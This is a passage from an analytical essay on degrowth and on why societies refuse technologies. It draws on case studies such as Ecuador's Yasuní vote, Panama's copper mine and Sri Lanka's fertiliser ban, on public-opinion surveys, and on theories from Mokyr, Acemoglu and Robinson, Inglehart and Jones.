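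The history fits Friedman's argument only in part. Americans answered the Great Depression with the New Deal, which Friedman admits is a major exception, and Southern states went on passing segregation laws after growth returned. Japan has grown slowly since the early 1990s and remains a stable democracy. His argument is also about the living standards of ordinary people, not GDP, so growth that goes mostly to the rich would not help.

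Advocates of degrowth can use that last point. If a country shared a reduction fairly, ordinary people might lose little compared with their neighbours. But they would still be worse off than before unless the rich bore nearly all of the loss. The richest tenth typically receives about a third of national income before tax, or more. If this group alone absorbed a 22% fall in output, it would have to give up about two-thirds of its income. Most voters would be happy with that, but the group includes many owners of firms and media companies, senior officials and large political donors.

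Kallis and colleagues accept much of this. They write that governments came to rely on growth because it eased conflict over who gets what, and that stagnation under capitalism puts institutions at risk. They propose making pensions, jobs and services less dependent on growth before it stops. This seems sensible whether or not a country chooses degrowth, since growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway. They also admit that researchers know little about the politics that could bring about a post-growth economy. Some writers hope that the conflicts would deepen democracy, but they offer little evidence.

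### What would happen to poor countries?

Degrowth's main advocates do not ask poor people to stay poor, though critics often accuse them of it. Hickel wants poorer countries to industrialise faster, and rich countries to use less so that the poorer ones can emit more for a time. But this limits what degrowth can do for the climate. China produces 32% of the world's fossil emissions, and India's will rise by about 4.4% this year. Even if rich countries' economies shrank for decades, the climate outcome would still depend mainly on how quickly Asia can build clean power.

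Trade is the harder problem. Clothing brings in most of Bangladesh's export earnings, and Vogel and Hickel list fast fashion among the things to cut. Kallis and colleagues acknowledge that lower demand in rich countries could seriously harm countries that rely on exports for jobs and to service their debts. They suggest that governments in those exporting countries could use industrial policy and borrow less in foreign currencies. Either would take years, and garment workers would lose their jobs in the meantime.

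Some advocates reply that the present system of trade makes poor countries poorer. *Post-growth economics* cites an estimate that rich countries drained $242 trillion from poorer ones between 1990 and 2015 through "unequal exchange", meaning that poor countries must export far more labour and resources than they get back in imports. The estimate values the poorer countries' contribution at rich-country prices. It is a useful measure of how unequal wages are, but poor countries would not receive that money if the trade stopped. South Korea, and later China and Vietnam, escaped mass poverty partly by selling to rich countries whose consumers kept buying more. Poor countries could perhaps develop without such customers by trading more with one another, but advocates of degrowth have yet to show how.

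## Has any country chosen to shrink its economy or close a major industry?

No country has planned a lasting cut in its output, but some have chosen to end or limit a single industry, as Germany and Italy did with nuclear power. Ecuador, Panama, Sri Lanka and New Zealand have made similar decisions since 2018, but Sri Lanka and New Zealand repealed their bans, Ecuador is still pumping oil that its voters chose to leave underground, and Panama has begun talks that could reopen the copper mine it closed.

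### Cuba and Japan

Until about 1990 the Soviet Union bought Cuba's sugar at high prices and sold Cuba cheap oil. When the Soviet bloc broke up, Cuban output fell by about a third in four years. The government handed out bicycles, broke up state farms and encouraged city residents to grow vegetables. Clinics stayed open and infant mortality remained low. Adults lost about five kilograms on average, and for some years fewer people died of diabetes and heart disease, which is why some writers on degrowth cite Cuba with approval.

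But poor diets also contributed to an epidemic of nerve damage that affected some 50,000 people, and in the summer of 1994 more than 30,000 Cubans left on rafts and small boats. Meanwhile, the government was trying to restart growth by courting tourists and foreign investors. Cuba's experience suggests that rationing and free health care can keep people alive through a deep slump. But it is poor evidence that people would accept a slump, because Cubans did not choose theirs and could not vote out the government.

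Japan's total output has grown by less than 1% a year on average since its property and share bubble burst in the early 1990s, yet it is still rich and its people live unusually long lives. Its governments never wanted slow growth, and tried to end it by cutting interest rates to almost nothing and borrowing until public debt exceeded two years' output. Much of the slowdown came from a shrinking workforce, and between 1998 and 2019 output per working-age adult rose slightly faster in Japan than in the United States. Japan therefore shows that a rich country can cope when its total output barely grows, but it is much weaker evidence that a country could cope if each worker produced less every year.

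### Ecuador's vote on Yasuní

Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, lies above some of Ecuador's largest oil reserves. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered to leave the oil in the ground in one part of the park, known as Block 43 or ITT, if other countries paid Ecuador $3.6 billion, about half of the expected revenue. They paid around $13 million. Correa withdrew the offer in 2013, and the state oil company, Petroecuador, began pumping in 2016.

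Campaigners spent years in court to get a referendum, and on 20 August 2023 almost 59% of voters chose to end drilling in the block. The block produced about 55,000 barrels a day, more than a tenth of Ecuador's oil, and Petroecuador expected to lose about $1.2 billion a year, or roughly 1% of GDP. The vote meets all four conditions for a real choice, since both sides had argued openly about the money. But most voters in Orellana, the oil province that contains the block, wanted drilling to continue.

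Ecuador's government had a year after the 2023 referendum to withdraw from the ITT oil block. It closed the first of the block's 247 wells when that year was up, and officials said closing the rest would take until 2029 (Morales, 2024, *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero*). At least 161 wells were still working in September 2026, when a blown fuse stopped that many (Silva, 2026, *Fuse Failure Shuts 161 Ecuador Oil Wells at Referendum-Hit ITT Block*). Industrial Info Resources' *Petroecuador Oil & Gas Production Reaches 370,000 BOED in June* puts the block's output at close to 40,000 barrels a day. Some of the fall in output since 2023 is probably the normal decline of ageing wells.

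Ecuador's government now wants to produce more oil. *Ecuador Courts Private Capital to Reverse Its Oil Decline* (Lopez, 2026) describes a plan to attract $41.5 billion over several rounds of bidding. *Ecuador Announces Launch of New Oil Auction for End of 2026*, by the campaign group Amazon Watch (2026), says indigenous nations have opposed drilling in the territories on offer for decades. Ecuador's voters had to rely on a government short of money to carry out their decision.

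### Panama's copper mine

Panama gave up much more when it closed Cobre Panamá, an open-pit mine that the Canadian company First Quantum had opened in 2019. The mine accounted for about 5% of the country's GDP and three-quarters of its goods exports. In October 2023 the government rushed through a law giving the company a new contract. Protesters blocked roads for weeks, objecting to foreign control, damage to forests and rivers, and the law's hasty passage. Early in November the legislature banned new metal-mining concessions, and on 28 November the Supreme Court ruled the contract unconstitutional. The government then closed the mine.

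Panama's economic growth fell from about 7% in 2023 to under 3% in 2024 after the copper mine closed, and thousands of miners lost their jobs. The economy still grew, because the canal, ports and banks earn far more than copper did. The legislature deliberately banned new mines, but the judges whose decision closed the existing one were ruling on a contract and did not have to decide whether Panama could afford to lose the mine.

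An open-pit mine is also expensive to close safely. *Panama panel backs path to Cobre Panama restart* (Jamasmie, 2026) reports that in September a committee of ministers recommended reopening the mine so that its profits could pay for closing it properly later. The government and First Quantum must now negotiate the state's share of the proceeds and environmental protection, according to La República's *Panamá negocia con First Quantum el reinicio de operaciones mina de cobre* (2026). Their first official meeting was due on 23 November 2026. The government said this did not mean a decision was imminent, as The Straits Times' *Panama government, First Quantum restart negotiations on Cobre Panama mine* (2026) notes, but First Quantum's shares rose 6% that morning.

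### Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban

President Gotabaya Rajapaksa had promised to make Sri Lankan farming organic over ten years. In spring 2021 his government imposed the change within a few weeks by banning imports of synthetic fertiliser and pesticides. He cited health and the environment, but the country was also running out of foreign currency and had spent about $260 million on fertiliser imports the year before. Farming produced around 8% of GDP and employed about a quarter of workers.

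Sri Lanka had far too little organic fertiliser to replace what it had banned. Farmers protested, tea and rice harvests fell, and the government lifted most of the ban in November, less than seven months after imposing it. By then farmers had planted much of the main rice crop, and the country could no longer afford to import much fertiliser. The 2022 rice harvest was about 40% smaller than the one before.

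In 2022 Sri Lanka stopped paying its foreign debts, its economy shrank by more than 7% and crowds drove Rajapaksa from office. The main causes were heavy borrowing, large tax cuts in 2019 and the loss of tourists during the pandemic. The ban, which people often blame for the crisis, contributed by making food scarcer and using up foreign currency on imported rice. It barely counts as a refusal under the four-part test, because the government expected organic methods to work almost as well and so never knowingly accepted a loss on this scale.

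### New Zealand's offshore permits

In April 2018 Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, announced that her government would issue no new permits for offshore oil and gas exploration, and parliament made this law in November. Companies kept their existing permits, so the ban did not close any operations. The industry produced about 1% of GDP, and officials estimated that the state would lose NZ$7.9 billion in revenue between 2027 and 2050. The government chose to accept this cost for the sake of the climate, though most of it would have fallen on later governments.

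A different coalition took office in 2023 and repealed the ban in 2025, after a gas shortage pushed up electricity prices. In July 2026 it awarded the first new offshore permit, as Schuler (2026) reported in *New Zealand Awards First New Offshore Oil and Gas Exploration Permit*. By then it had accepted six applications to prospect or explore, according to the New Zealand Government's *New entrant seeks to expand exploration portfolio* (2026).

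The industry association Energy Resources Aotearoa blames the ban for the shortage. Its chief executive says in *First exploration approval advances gas rebuild* (2026) that the ban "caused lasting damage". Gas reserves fell by 23% in the year to January 2026, to their lowest level in more than 20 years, according to a Xinhua report carried by East Money (2026). But companies could keep drilling the fields that hold these reserves throughout the ban, and a new offshore field usually takes about ten years to start producing. The ban may have discouraged investment in the old fields, but it cannot have caused most of the shortage. If New Zealand had kept the ban, its main effects would have come in the 2030s.

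None of these four countries was trying to give up growth. Ecuadorians voted to protect a forest and the people living in it, and Panamanians were partly objecting to a bad deal.

### Bhutan's Gross National Happiness

Bhutan, a Himalayan kingdom of fewer than 800,000 people, is the country most often credited with replacing growth as a national goal. In the 1970s its king said that Gross National Happiness mattered more than gross national product, and the 2008 constitution requires the state to promote the conditions for it.

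Bhutan's government has measured gross national happiness with a survey since 2010. The index covers nine areas of life, including health, education, use of time, culture, community, the environment and living standards. Household income is one of three measures of living standards, so it counts for only about 4% of the total. The survey classes people as happy if they have enough in about two-thirds of the index, even if they don't feel happy. The government calculates the index by multiplying the share of people who are not yet happy by the average share of conditions they lack, then subtracting the result from 1. In 2022, 51.9% were not yet happy and lacked about 42% of the conditions, which gives 1 − (0.519 × 0.42), or about 0.78, up from 0.74 in 2010.

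The idea has also influenced policy. Officials score a draft policy on more than 20 criteria, such as its likely effect on stress, corruption or wildlife, and send it back if the total is too low. In the best-known case, 19 of 24 officials favoured joining the World Trade Organization before the scoring and 19 opposed it afterwards, and Bhutan did not join. The constitution also requires forest to cover at least 60% of the country, and a daily fee limits the number of tourists.

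These rules shaped Bhutan's growth but did not end it. From the 1980s until the pandemic the economy grew by around 7% a year, largely by selling hydroelectricity to India. Despite its attention to culture and community, the government stripped many Nepali-speaking residents of citizenship around 1990, and about 100,000 people fled or were expelled.

Young Bhutanese have been leaving in large numbers since the borders reopened in 2022, mostly for Australia, and the prime minister has said about 9% of the population has left. They go mainly for better pay and study, which Bhutan, with an income per person of about $4,000, finds hard to match. The government has responded by pursuing growth more openly. It wants Bhutan to be a high-income country by 2034, mines bitcoin with hydropower, and in 2023 announced a new city at Gelephu, on the Indian border, with its own laws to attract foreign investors.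 Officials present the city as an expression of Gross National Happiness, and it may turn out to be one, but Bhutan is no longer a good example of a country content with a modest income.

### What people say about degrowth

Bhutan's goal came from its king, but a rich democracy would need voters to support a turn away from growth. Surveys of their views seem to contradict one another. In *Assessing public support for degrowth*, Krpan, Basso, Hickel and Kallis (2025) questioned 5,454 people in Britain and the United States in late 2023. Hickel and Kallis are two of degrowth's leading advocates. To separate reactions to the word "degrowth" from reactions to its content, they randomly chose what each person saw in one of their two experiments. The table gives the share who supported what they saw.

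| What people saw | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the proposal, with no label | 82% | 72% |
| The same description, labelled "degrowth" | 74% | 68% |
| The word "degrowth" alone | 20% | 13% |

The label "degrowth" on its own puts people off, but it barely reduces support once they have read what it stands for. Support was also no lower among people with higher incomes, according to LSE's *First comprehensive investigation shows large support for core ideas of ‘degrowth’* (2025).

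These majorities are real but not very enthusiastic. The average rating was between 5 and 5.4 on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant "somewhat support". People also tend to approve of anything that sounds pleasant. Hickel's *How popular is ecosocialist transformation?* reports that the phrase "well-being economy", with no explanation, won 51–81% support in Britain. The proposal described to respondents included public services, guaranteed jobs, less "damaging and unnecessary" production and less purchasing power for the rich. Hickel's summary doesn't mention anyone else losing income, and respondents could decide for themselves which production was unnecessary.

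A larger survey gives the opposite impression. Savin, King and colleagues (2026), in *Views of EU citizens on economic growth and implications for climate policy*, asked 16,781 people in 13 countries whether growth was necessary for environmental protection, life satisfaction, public services and a stable economy. About 60% held pro-growth views, 32% were indifferent and 8% were sceptical. Support ranged from 69% in Spain to 52% in Denmark, and was lower in richer and more equal countries.

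All four of those statements favoured growth, and some people agree with almost any statement, so the survey may overstate support for growth, much as Krpan and colleagues may overstate support for degrowth. Both findings can also be true, because many people want shorter hours and better services but believe that growth pays for them. When earlier surveys in Spain, Australia and Britain asked people to choose between degrowth, green growth and some alternatives, 10–15% chose degrowth and generally 50–60% chose green growth.

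### Would the support survive a loss of income?

Most surveys on degrowth do not ask people to give anything up. In *Public support for degrowth policies and sufficiency behaviours in the United States*, O’Dell, Contu and Shreedhar came closer by asking 1,012 Americans to choose between packages of policies. They found particular support for limits on fossil fuels and for universal health care. But the shorter working week they described left income unchanged, which would be hard to achieve in a shrinking economy.

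Support for climate policy does fall when researchers mention a loss of income. The think tank Bruegel asked 1,500 people in each of five EU countries to judge randomly varied climate policies. At least 43% supported the EU's existing target for cutting emissions if their income stayed the same, but only about 36% did if it fell, according to Bruegel's *How sensitive are Europeans to income losses related to climate policies?*. A gain in income did not make up for a weaker target, so people seemed willing to forgo extra money but not to lose what they had. The drop is moderate, but the losses were hypothetical, and Bruegel thinks real ones would reduce support more. Nicoli (2026), in *Climate at what cost?*, reports a very similar result from five countries, though it may come from the same experiment.

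Germany is a more realistic test of whether people will accept lower growth, because its economy stagnated after 2022. Clean Energy Wire's *Fewer people in Germany ready to accept economic losses to save climate* reports that nearly 65% of Germans said in 2022 that they would accept lower growth to protect the climate, but only 52% said so by late 2025. The share who thought climate change was real hardly changed over that time, while more people worried about the economy.

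Happiness data point the same way. De Neve, Ward and De Keulenaer (2018), in *The asymmetric experience of positive and negative economic growth*, found that people's wellbeing is more than twice as sensitive to a shrinking economy as to a growing one. Greek output grew by over 50% between 1981 and 2008 while life satisfaction rose by only 5–10%, and VoxEU uses Greece as an example of how a recession can undo years of such gains. Even if a reduction were planned and fairly shared, some workers would lose jobs they had trained for. Like the voters of Orellana, they would probably vote differently from people with less to lose.

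Switzerland has voted on something close to shrinking its economy. On 9 February 2025, almost 70% of voters rejected a proposal to bring the country's consumption within the planet's environmental limits in ten years. Opponents had warned that it would make people poorer.

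## Why do societies turn away?

Swiss voters rejected limits on consumption partly because they feared becoming poorer, and the same fear has often turned people against new machines. But many refusals had other causes. Some followed disputes over money inside governments, and others may reflect the values of people who grew up secure, the importance rich people attach to safety, or an accident that a protest movement could use. Each explanation fits some cases well and others badly.

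### People who would lose from a new technology

Mokyr (1997) argues in *The Political Economy of Technological Change* that few countries have ever left firms alone to decide which techniques to adopt, although economists often assume that firms adopt a technique if it raises profits. He distinguishes three ways to decide: leaving the choice to the market, giving it to an authority (such as a parliament, a court, a panel of experts or even a violent mob), or holding a vote. A market gives the most weight to people with the most money to spend. It gives opponents little power, because they can refuse to buy a product but cannot stop others from buying it. People who expect to lose in the market therefore try to move the decision elsewhere.

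In principle the winners from a better technique could pay the losers, since it adds more to output than it takes away. Mokyr thinks this rarely happens directly, because it is hard to identify the losers, measure what they lost and make many winners contribute.

His account predicts who will resist. Owners of machinery seldom resist, because they can sell the old machines and buy the new ones. British mill owners who relied on water power mostly bought steam engines when they became cheaper to run. A craftsman cannot sell his skill and buy another, and learning becomes harder with age, so older skilled workers should resist most, even if their children would gain. Owners should resist only when they cannot afford to switch. In the eighteenth century, Norwegian fishermen opposed fishing with multiple lines, which caught more fish but needed equipment that only the richer fishermen could buy.

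There is plenty of evidence that people resist innovations that threaten their livelihoods. In 1855 the cabinetmakers' guild of Vienna sued Michael Thonet, who had invented a way of making furniture from bent wood, because he was not a registered cabinetmaker. The court dismissed the suit and gave his workshop a special imperial status. Late in the nineteenth century, small German shopkeepers persuaded the larger states to tax department stores. The best statistical evidence comes from a comparison of thousands of parishes, which links threshing machines to the Swing riots.

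Some of Mokyr's examples are weaker. He reports that historians blame Bombay's militant trade unions for the city's loss of much of the Indian cotton market in the 1920s and 1930s. But he also reports that workers blocked larger spindles in Ahmedabad and Sholapur, so resistance alone cannot explain why Bombay fell behind. Japanese villagers kept their guns throughout the Tokugawa period, though Mokyr writes that the government eliminated muskets and repeats the claim of a ban in *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?* (2002).

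In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (1996), Mokyr argues that resistance to new technology can be a useful source of stability. His example of too little resistance is the American aircraft industry after the First World War, where makers changed their designs so often that they probably delayed a cheap standard plane.

Threatened livelihoods cannot explain Austria's vote against nuclear power, because few of the people who voted no had a job or a skill at stake. Nor can they explain Gandhi, who had no trade to protect. Mokyr's *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (1992) allows for such people, listing intellectuals who oppose new technology on principle alongside those with something to lose.

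### Rulers who fear for their power

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that a powerful group has good reason to block a technology only if it would lose power as a result. If it would lose only money, it could allow the technology and use its power to take a share of the gains. New industries might weaken the group by enriching rivals or bringing discontented workers together in cities. Rulers cannot rely on a promise of compensation for losing power, because they could no longer enforce it.

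A simplified example shows a surprising result of Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Suppose a new technology would raise output, and with it the ruler's tax income, by 10%.

- A weak ruler has a 50% chance of keeping power if he allows the technology. If he blocks it, his chance is only 40%, because people will replace him to get it. He allows it.
- A very secure ruler will keep power either way, so he allows it and collects the extra tax.
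- A ruler between these extremes has a 60% chance of keeping power if he allows the technology and 70% if he blocks it. Allowing it is worth 1.1 × 0.60 = 0.66 to him and blocking it is worth 0.70, so he blocks it.

Rulers would therefore be likely to block new technology when they are strong enough to get away with it but not strong enough to feel safe. They would also do so more often when holding power is very profitable and when workers have little education, which makes the gains from industry smaller. A foreign threat would make them more willing to allow new technology, because a backward country is easier to invade.

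The best evidence comes from nineteenth-century Europe. On an index of industrial output per person that sets Britain in 1900 at 100, Britain rose from 16 in 1800 to 64 in 1860, while Austria-Hungary rose only from 7 to 11 and Russia from 6 to 8. The Austrian emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Russian officials feared that railways and factories would help revolutionaries, and changed their policy only after Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856. Their fear was reasonable, since industrial workers played a large part in the revolution of 1905. British landowners let industry grow even though it lowered the value of their land, and they kept much of their political power for decades.

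Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of this history speculative, and it has two weaknesses. They repeat a claim that Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855. It built at least two, including a state line of about 650 kilometres from St Petersburg to Moscow, so the tsar was less hostile to railways than they suggest. More seriously, they have no separate measure of how secure a ruler felt. Prussian landowners opposed industry in the east of the country before 1848 and accepted it after they had allied themselves with industrialists. Acemoglu and Robinson say the alliance made the landowners secure. That may be right, but a historian could call any ruler who allowed industry "secure" after the event.

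The argument is part of a larger body of research that uses political institutions to explain why poor countries do not simply copy rich ones. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) awarded that year's economics prize to Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and Robinson for this research.

Of the refusals, Japan's isolation under the Tokugawa probably best fits the idea that rulers block technology to protect their power. The shoguns wanted to keep foreign weapons from rival lords, and they gave up the policy after American warships arrived. The German ban on the ribbon loom fits badly, because the loom threatened ribbon weavers and not the emperor who banned it. The idea also explains little about modern democracies. The German ministers who closed reactors did not see nuclear engineers as rivals for power.

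### Disputes inside governments over money

A government seldom acts as one decision-maker, and one part of it may pay for a project while another gets the benefit. The part that pays then has good reason to end the project when it can. If a project stopped for this reason, we would expect it to have ended soon after the people paying for it gained control, and private users to have been free to carry on.

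The end of the Ming voyages fits this well, because the ministries had paid for them while the emperor kept the proceeds. The cancellations of the American supersonic airliner and the last Apollo flights fit it more loosely. In both cases officials or legislators wanted the money for something else.

Whether a new technique is adopted can depend on who has authority, as Mokyr's example from the United States Navy shows. In the early 1900s, naval officers resisted continuous-aim firing, in which a gunner keeps the gun on its target while the ship rolls. William Sims, the officer promoting the method, bypassed his superiors and the bureau responsible for naval guns by writing directly to President Theodore Roosevelt, and the navy adopted the method. Governments control most transport, public health and weapons, so changes in these areas usually need official approval, and a single office can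 hold them up.

Budget disputes can explain why a state stops paying for something, but not why it forbids other people to do it at their own expense. They therefore don't explain New Zealand's ban on new offshore oil and gas permits, which the government expected to cost the state billions of dollars and from which no department stood to gain.

### The values of people who grew up secure

Ronald Inglehart, an American political scientist, gave the best-known explanation for the loss of enthusiasm for growth around 1970. He thought people care most about whatever they lack, so those short of food or safety put these first, while those who have enough give more weight to freedom, self-expression and the quality of life. He also thought people form their basic values before adulthood and mostly keep them. Prosperity would then change a country's values slowly, as people who had grown up secure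 replaced those who had not.

In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), Inglehart tested this with surveys of about 10,400 people in Britain, West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. In February and March 1970, interviewers asked each person to choose the two most desirable of four goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, protecting free speech, and giving people more say in political decisions. He classed those who chose order and prices as materialists, those who chose free speech and more say as what he later called post-materialists, and everyone else as mixed. The share of materialists ranged from 30% in the Netherlands to 43% in West Germany, and the share of post-materialists from 8% in Britain to 17% in the Netherlands.

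The differences between age groups were much larger. Among people aged 65 or over, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1. Among those under about 25, there were slightly more post-materialists than materialists.

One survey cannot show whether this was a difference between generations or whether people become more materialist as they age. *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) followed the same generations through 35 years of surveys. No generation became more materialist overall, as each would have if ageing were the cause, and most ended slightly more post-materialist than they began. The balance changed as older people died. In the six countries, materialists were four times as common as post-materialists in the early 1970s but slightly less common by 2006. Comparisons between countries point the same way. Pakistan had 55 materialists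 for every post-materialist, while Sweden had five post-materialists for every materialist.

The main criticism is that concern about the economy returns in hard times. Inglehart found in *Post-Materialism in an Environment of Insecurity* (1981) that the recession of the mid-1970s had a significant effect, and in the longer series every generation moved towards materialism when the economy did badly, especially when inflation was high. He regards these as temporary dips. But the survey exaggerates them, because one of its four goals is fighting rising prices, which people might choose when prices are soaring even if their values have not changed.

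Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, used surveys from eight Western European countries between 1973 and 1984 to test whether economic security in youth has a lasting effect on people's values. They found that education and the state of the economy at the time of the survey mattered more. If they are right, prosperity still encourages post-materialist values, but a long slump could undo them in people who already hold them.

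The change has also nearly stopped in Western Europe. People born after 1965 are no more post-materialist than those born in the twenty years before them. Inglehart blames unemployment, welfare cuts and growing inequality, which fits his theory. Unless life becomes more secure again, the shift will end when the last generations born before the war have died.

The theory fits the mood of 1968–72, when people raised during the post-war boom were becoming adults, and the rise of Green parties soon afterwards. It does not fit the decline of zero growth, which lost most of its appeal after 1973 even though post-materialists became more common for another three decades. This is probably because the surveys ask people which goals matter most, not what they would give up. A person can put free speech above fighting inflation and still expect a pay rise every year.

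### Why riches may make safety worth more

Inglehart's theory depends on people's values changing. The economist Charles Jones shows that a rich society might choose safety over growth even if its values stayed the same. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) starts from the fact that some new technologies kill people. In a 2010 draft, Jones compares the choice between safety and growth to driving, which can be slow and safe or fast and reckless. People in a rich society have more reason to choose safety, because someone who already eats sushi for lunch and dinner gains little from having it for breakfast too, but gains a lot from living another day.

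Let c be a person's consumption in a year, and suppose the benefit (or "utility") of that year is ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ). The number γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death, which counts as zero. One more unit of consumption adds c^(−γ) to utility. Dividing the utility of the whole year by this amount gives the value of a year of life in goods, and dividing again by c gives its value in years of consumption:

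value of a year of life = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

If γ = 2 and ū = 7, this is 7c − 1. If γ = 1, utility and the value of a year of life both equal ū + log c. The table uses ū = 6 when γ = 1, so that both cases start at the same value.

| Consumption | Value of a year of life when γ = 2 | Value with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 13 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 27 | 7.4 |

When γ = 2, a person who becomes four times richer values a year of life at 27 years of consumption instead of 6. Since their annual consumption has also quadrupled, the value in goods rises 18-fold, from 6 to 108 times their original annual consumption.

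Jones then imagines a generation deciding whether to do research that would raise its consumption by 2% but have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The gain is worth about 0.02 years of consumption. The expected loss is a thousandth of the value of life, so with γ = 2 it is 0.006 years when consumption is 1, 0.013 when it is 2 and 0.027 when it is 4. Research is worth the risk at the first two levels but not the third, and this society would stop when it was about three times as rich as at the start.

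The result depends heavily on γ. With logarithmic utility, research also stops eventually, as Jones says, but in this example only after consumption has grown about a million-fold. If γ is below 1 and ū is zero, the value of life stays in fixed proportion to consumption, and research that was worth the risk at the start stays worth it.

The 2013 draft of *Life and Growth* adds safety research to the model. Scientists and workers can produce either ordinary goods or life-saving ones, such as medicines, seat belts and equipment that cleans the smoke from power stations. As safety improves, further safety research becomes less useful because there are fewer deaths left to prevent. But each life is worth more as people get richer. Let β be the percentage by which the death rate falls when spending on life-saving goods rises by 1%. If γ is greater than 1 + β, the rising value of life outweighs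 the shrinking number of deaths left to prevent, and society should keep moving scientists and workers from ordinary goods to life-saving ones.

Growth in ordinary consumption then slows but does not stop. Suppose population grows by 1% a year and consumption could grow by 2%. With γ = 2 and β = 0.25, the best long-run growth rate for consumption is about 0.9% under Jones's formula. GDP still grows by 2% because it includes the life-saving goods. So the model describes a change in what a society produces and is not an argument for degrowth.

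The evidence for it is suggestive. Health made up about 7% of American research spending in 1960 and about 25% in 2007. Across eight rich countries, health's share of research spending rose from 9% to 16% between 1991 and 2006. Medical equipment and drugs accounted for about 4% of American patents in 1963 and more than 13% in 1999. In a research summary for the NBER (2013), Jones adds that health spending has risen as a share of GDP in every OECD country with data.

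Estimates of β range from 0.10 to about 0.29, so γ would have to be above about 1.3. Many economists use values above 1.5, but some studies of how people save imply a value below 1. Direct evidence on the value of life is also mixed. Two studies that tracked it over time found that it rose about twice as fast as income, which implies a γ of about 2. But a comparison of many separate studies found that it rises more slowly than income.

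The model also makes strong assumptions. A planner chooses what is best for a typical person, so there are no companies, voters or pressure groups. Invention is equally hard in both kinds of research, and people's tastes never change. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) casts doubt on the assumption about tastes. It uses the rising value that Americans put on their lives to estimate that lifetime utility has grown more than fivefold since 1940, while the usual formulas with fixed tastes give only about a doubling. If the higher estimate is right, life became more valuable partly because new and better goods improved it, and not only because extra consumption lost its appeal. But the estimate depends heavily on the interest rate. With a rate 4 percentage points higher, the same method shows lifetime utility falling by more than half.

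Germany's nuclear phase-out clearly doesn't fit Jones's account. A rich country that put a high value on safety should have closed its coal plants first, because they killed far more people than its reactors did. The reluctance to infect volunteers in vaccine trials doesn't fit either, since faster trials might have saved lives. Jones describes what a society should do if it judges risks correctly, but people often fear the wrong ones.

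### Accidents and the movements that use them

An accident can change which risks people notice. Mokyr says this matters most for new technology because buyers know less than sellers about a new product and some harm cannot be undone, so people want an impartial judge to approve it. He thinks disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, keep up the demand for official approval even though the harm was small compared with the benefits of medical progress. Disputes between experts add to the pressure because they make people want a say themselves.

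An accident rarely leads to a new law by itself. In the United States, Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, but his bill was stuck in Congress. In the summer of 1962, the news that thalidomide caused birth defects revived the bill and won it enough votes to become law that October. The American regulator had never approved thalidomide, and the law's main change was to require companies to prove that their medicines work, which had little to do with birth defects.

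If refusals happen this way, the same accident should lead to a ban in some countries and not in others, depending on whether an organised movement already wants one and has a way to get it, such as a referendum, a court or a place in a coalition government. Nuclear accidents are the best evidence for this. Chernobyl and Fukushima led to closures in Italy and Germany but not in France, where opponents had no comparable way to force a decision.

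Movements against a technology do not always need an accident to succeed. Austrians voted against nuclear power a few months before the Three Mile Island accident. European shoppers rejected genetically modified crops soon after the mad cow scandal, though no such crop had harmed anyone. Environmental groups have stopped experiments in cooling the planet that were too small to cause a disaster. Organised movements therefore seem to matter more than accidents, which mainly determine when the movements win.

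Movements may also want to change the direction of technology rather than stop it. Mokyr notes that when two techniques could replace an old one, a group may oppose the one the market would choose because the group prefers the other. Many opponents of nuclear power, for example, wanted wind and solar power.

### Which explanation fits which case

There was usually more than one cause, and the table names the main one. The explanations above don't fully account for Gandhi's campaign or the Amish rules. Gandhi opposed industry on principle. The Amish fear losing their community, which Mokyr counts among the losses that make people resist, although it is unrelated to income.

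| Case | Best explanation | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| End of the Ming voyages | Dispute inside the government over money | Why the law still banned private voyages abroad |
| Japan's isolation | Rulers' fear for their power | Why the shoguns still allowed some Dutch and Chinese trade |
| Bans on the ribbon loom | Threatened livelihoods | Why the emperor took the weavers' side |
| Luddites and Swing rioters | Threatened livelihoods | Why Nottinghamshire knitters broke a machine they had long used |
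| Gandhi's homespun campaign | Opposition on principle | Why most Indians went on buying mill cloth |
| Amish rules | Fear of losing the community | Why other rural churches accepted the same devices |
| Doubts about growth around 1970 | Values of people who grew up secure | Why the doubts faded as such people became more common |
| American supersonic airliner | Dispute over public money, with an organised movement | Why the government later banned supersonic flights over land |
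| Last Apollo flights | Dispute over public money | Why Nixon also tried to cancel flights for fear of deaths |
| Pause on recombinant DNA | High value placed on safety | Why scientists in a competitive field trusted one another to comply |
| Nuclear closures in Germany and Italy | Accidents and organised movements | Why there was little concern about deaths from coal |
| Austria's nuclear vote | Organised movement | Why some people voted mainly against the chancellor |
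| Europe's refusal of modified crops | Organised movement after a food scandal | Why Spanish farmers still grow modified maize |
| New Zealand's offshore permits | Values of people who grew up secure | Why the next government repealed the ban |

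## Are technological trajectories chosen or inevitable?

Technological determinists doubt an assumption behind all of these explanations, that refusing a technology makes a difference. They think technology develops by its own logic, so a country that turns down a machine only leaves it to others. History supports them fairly well on whether someone will eventually invent a thing, but much less on when people get it and in what form they use it. Writers on both sides often fail to separate these three questions.

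### Strong and weak determinism

The American economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, separated the claim that technology develops in a fixed order from the claim that a society's technology shapes its social relations. Marx made the second claim when he remarked that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. Strong determinists hold both claims without reservation. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, defines weak determinists as those who accept that society also acts on technology but think technology has the larger influence. Heilbroner was a weak determinist.

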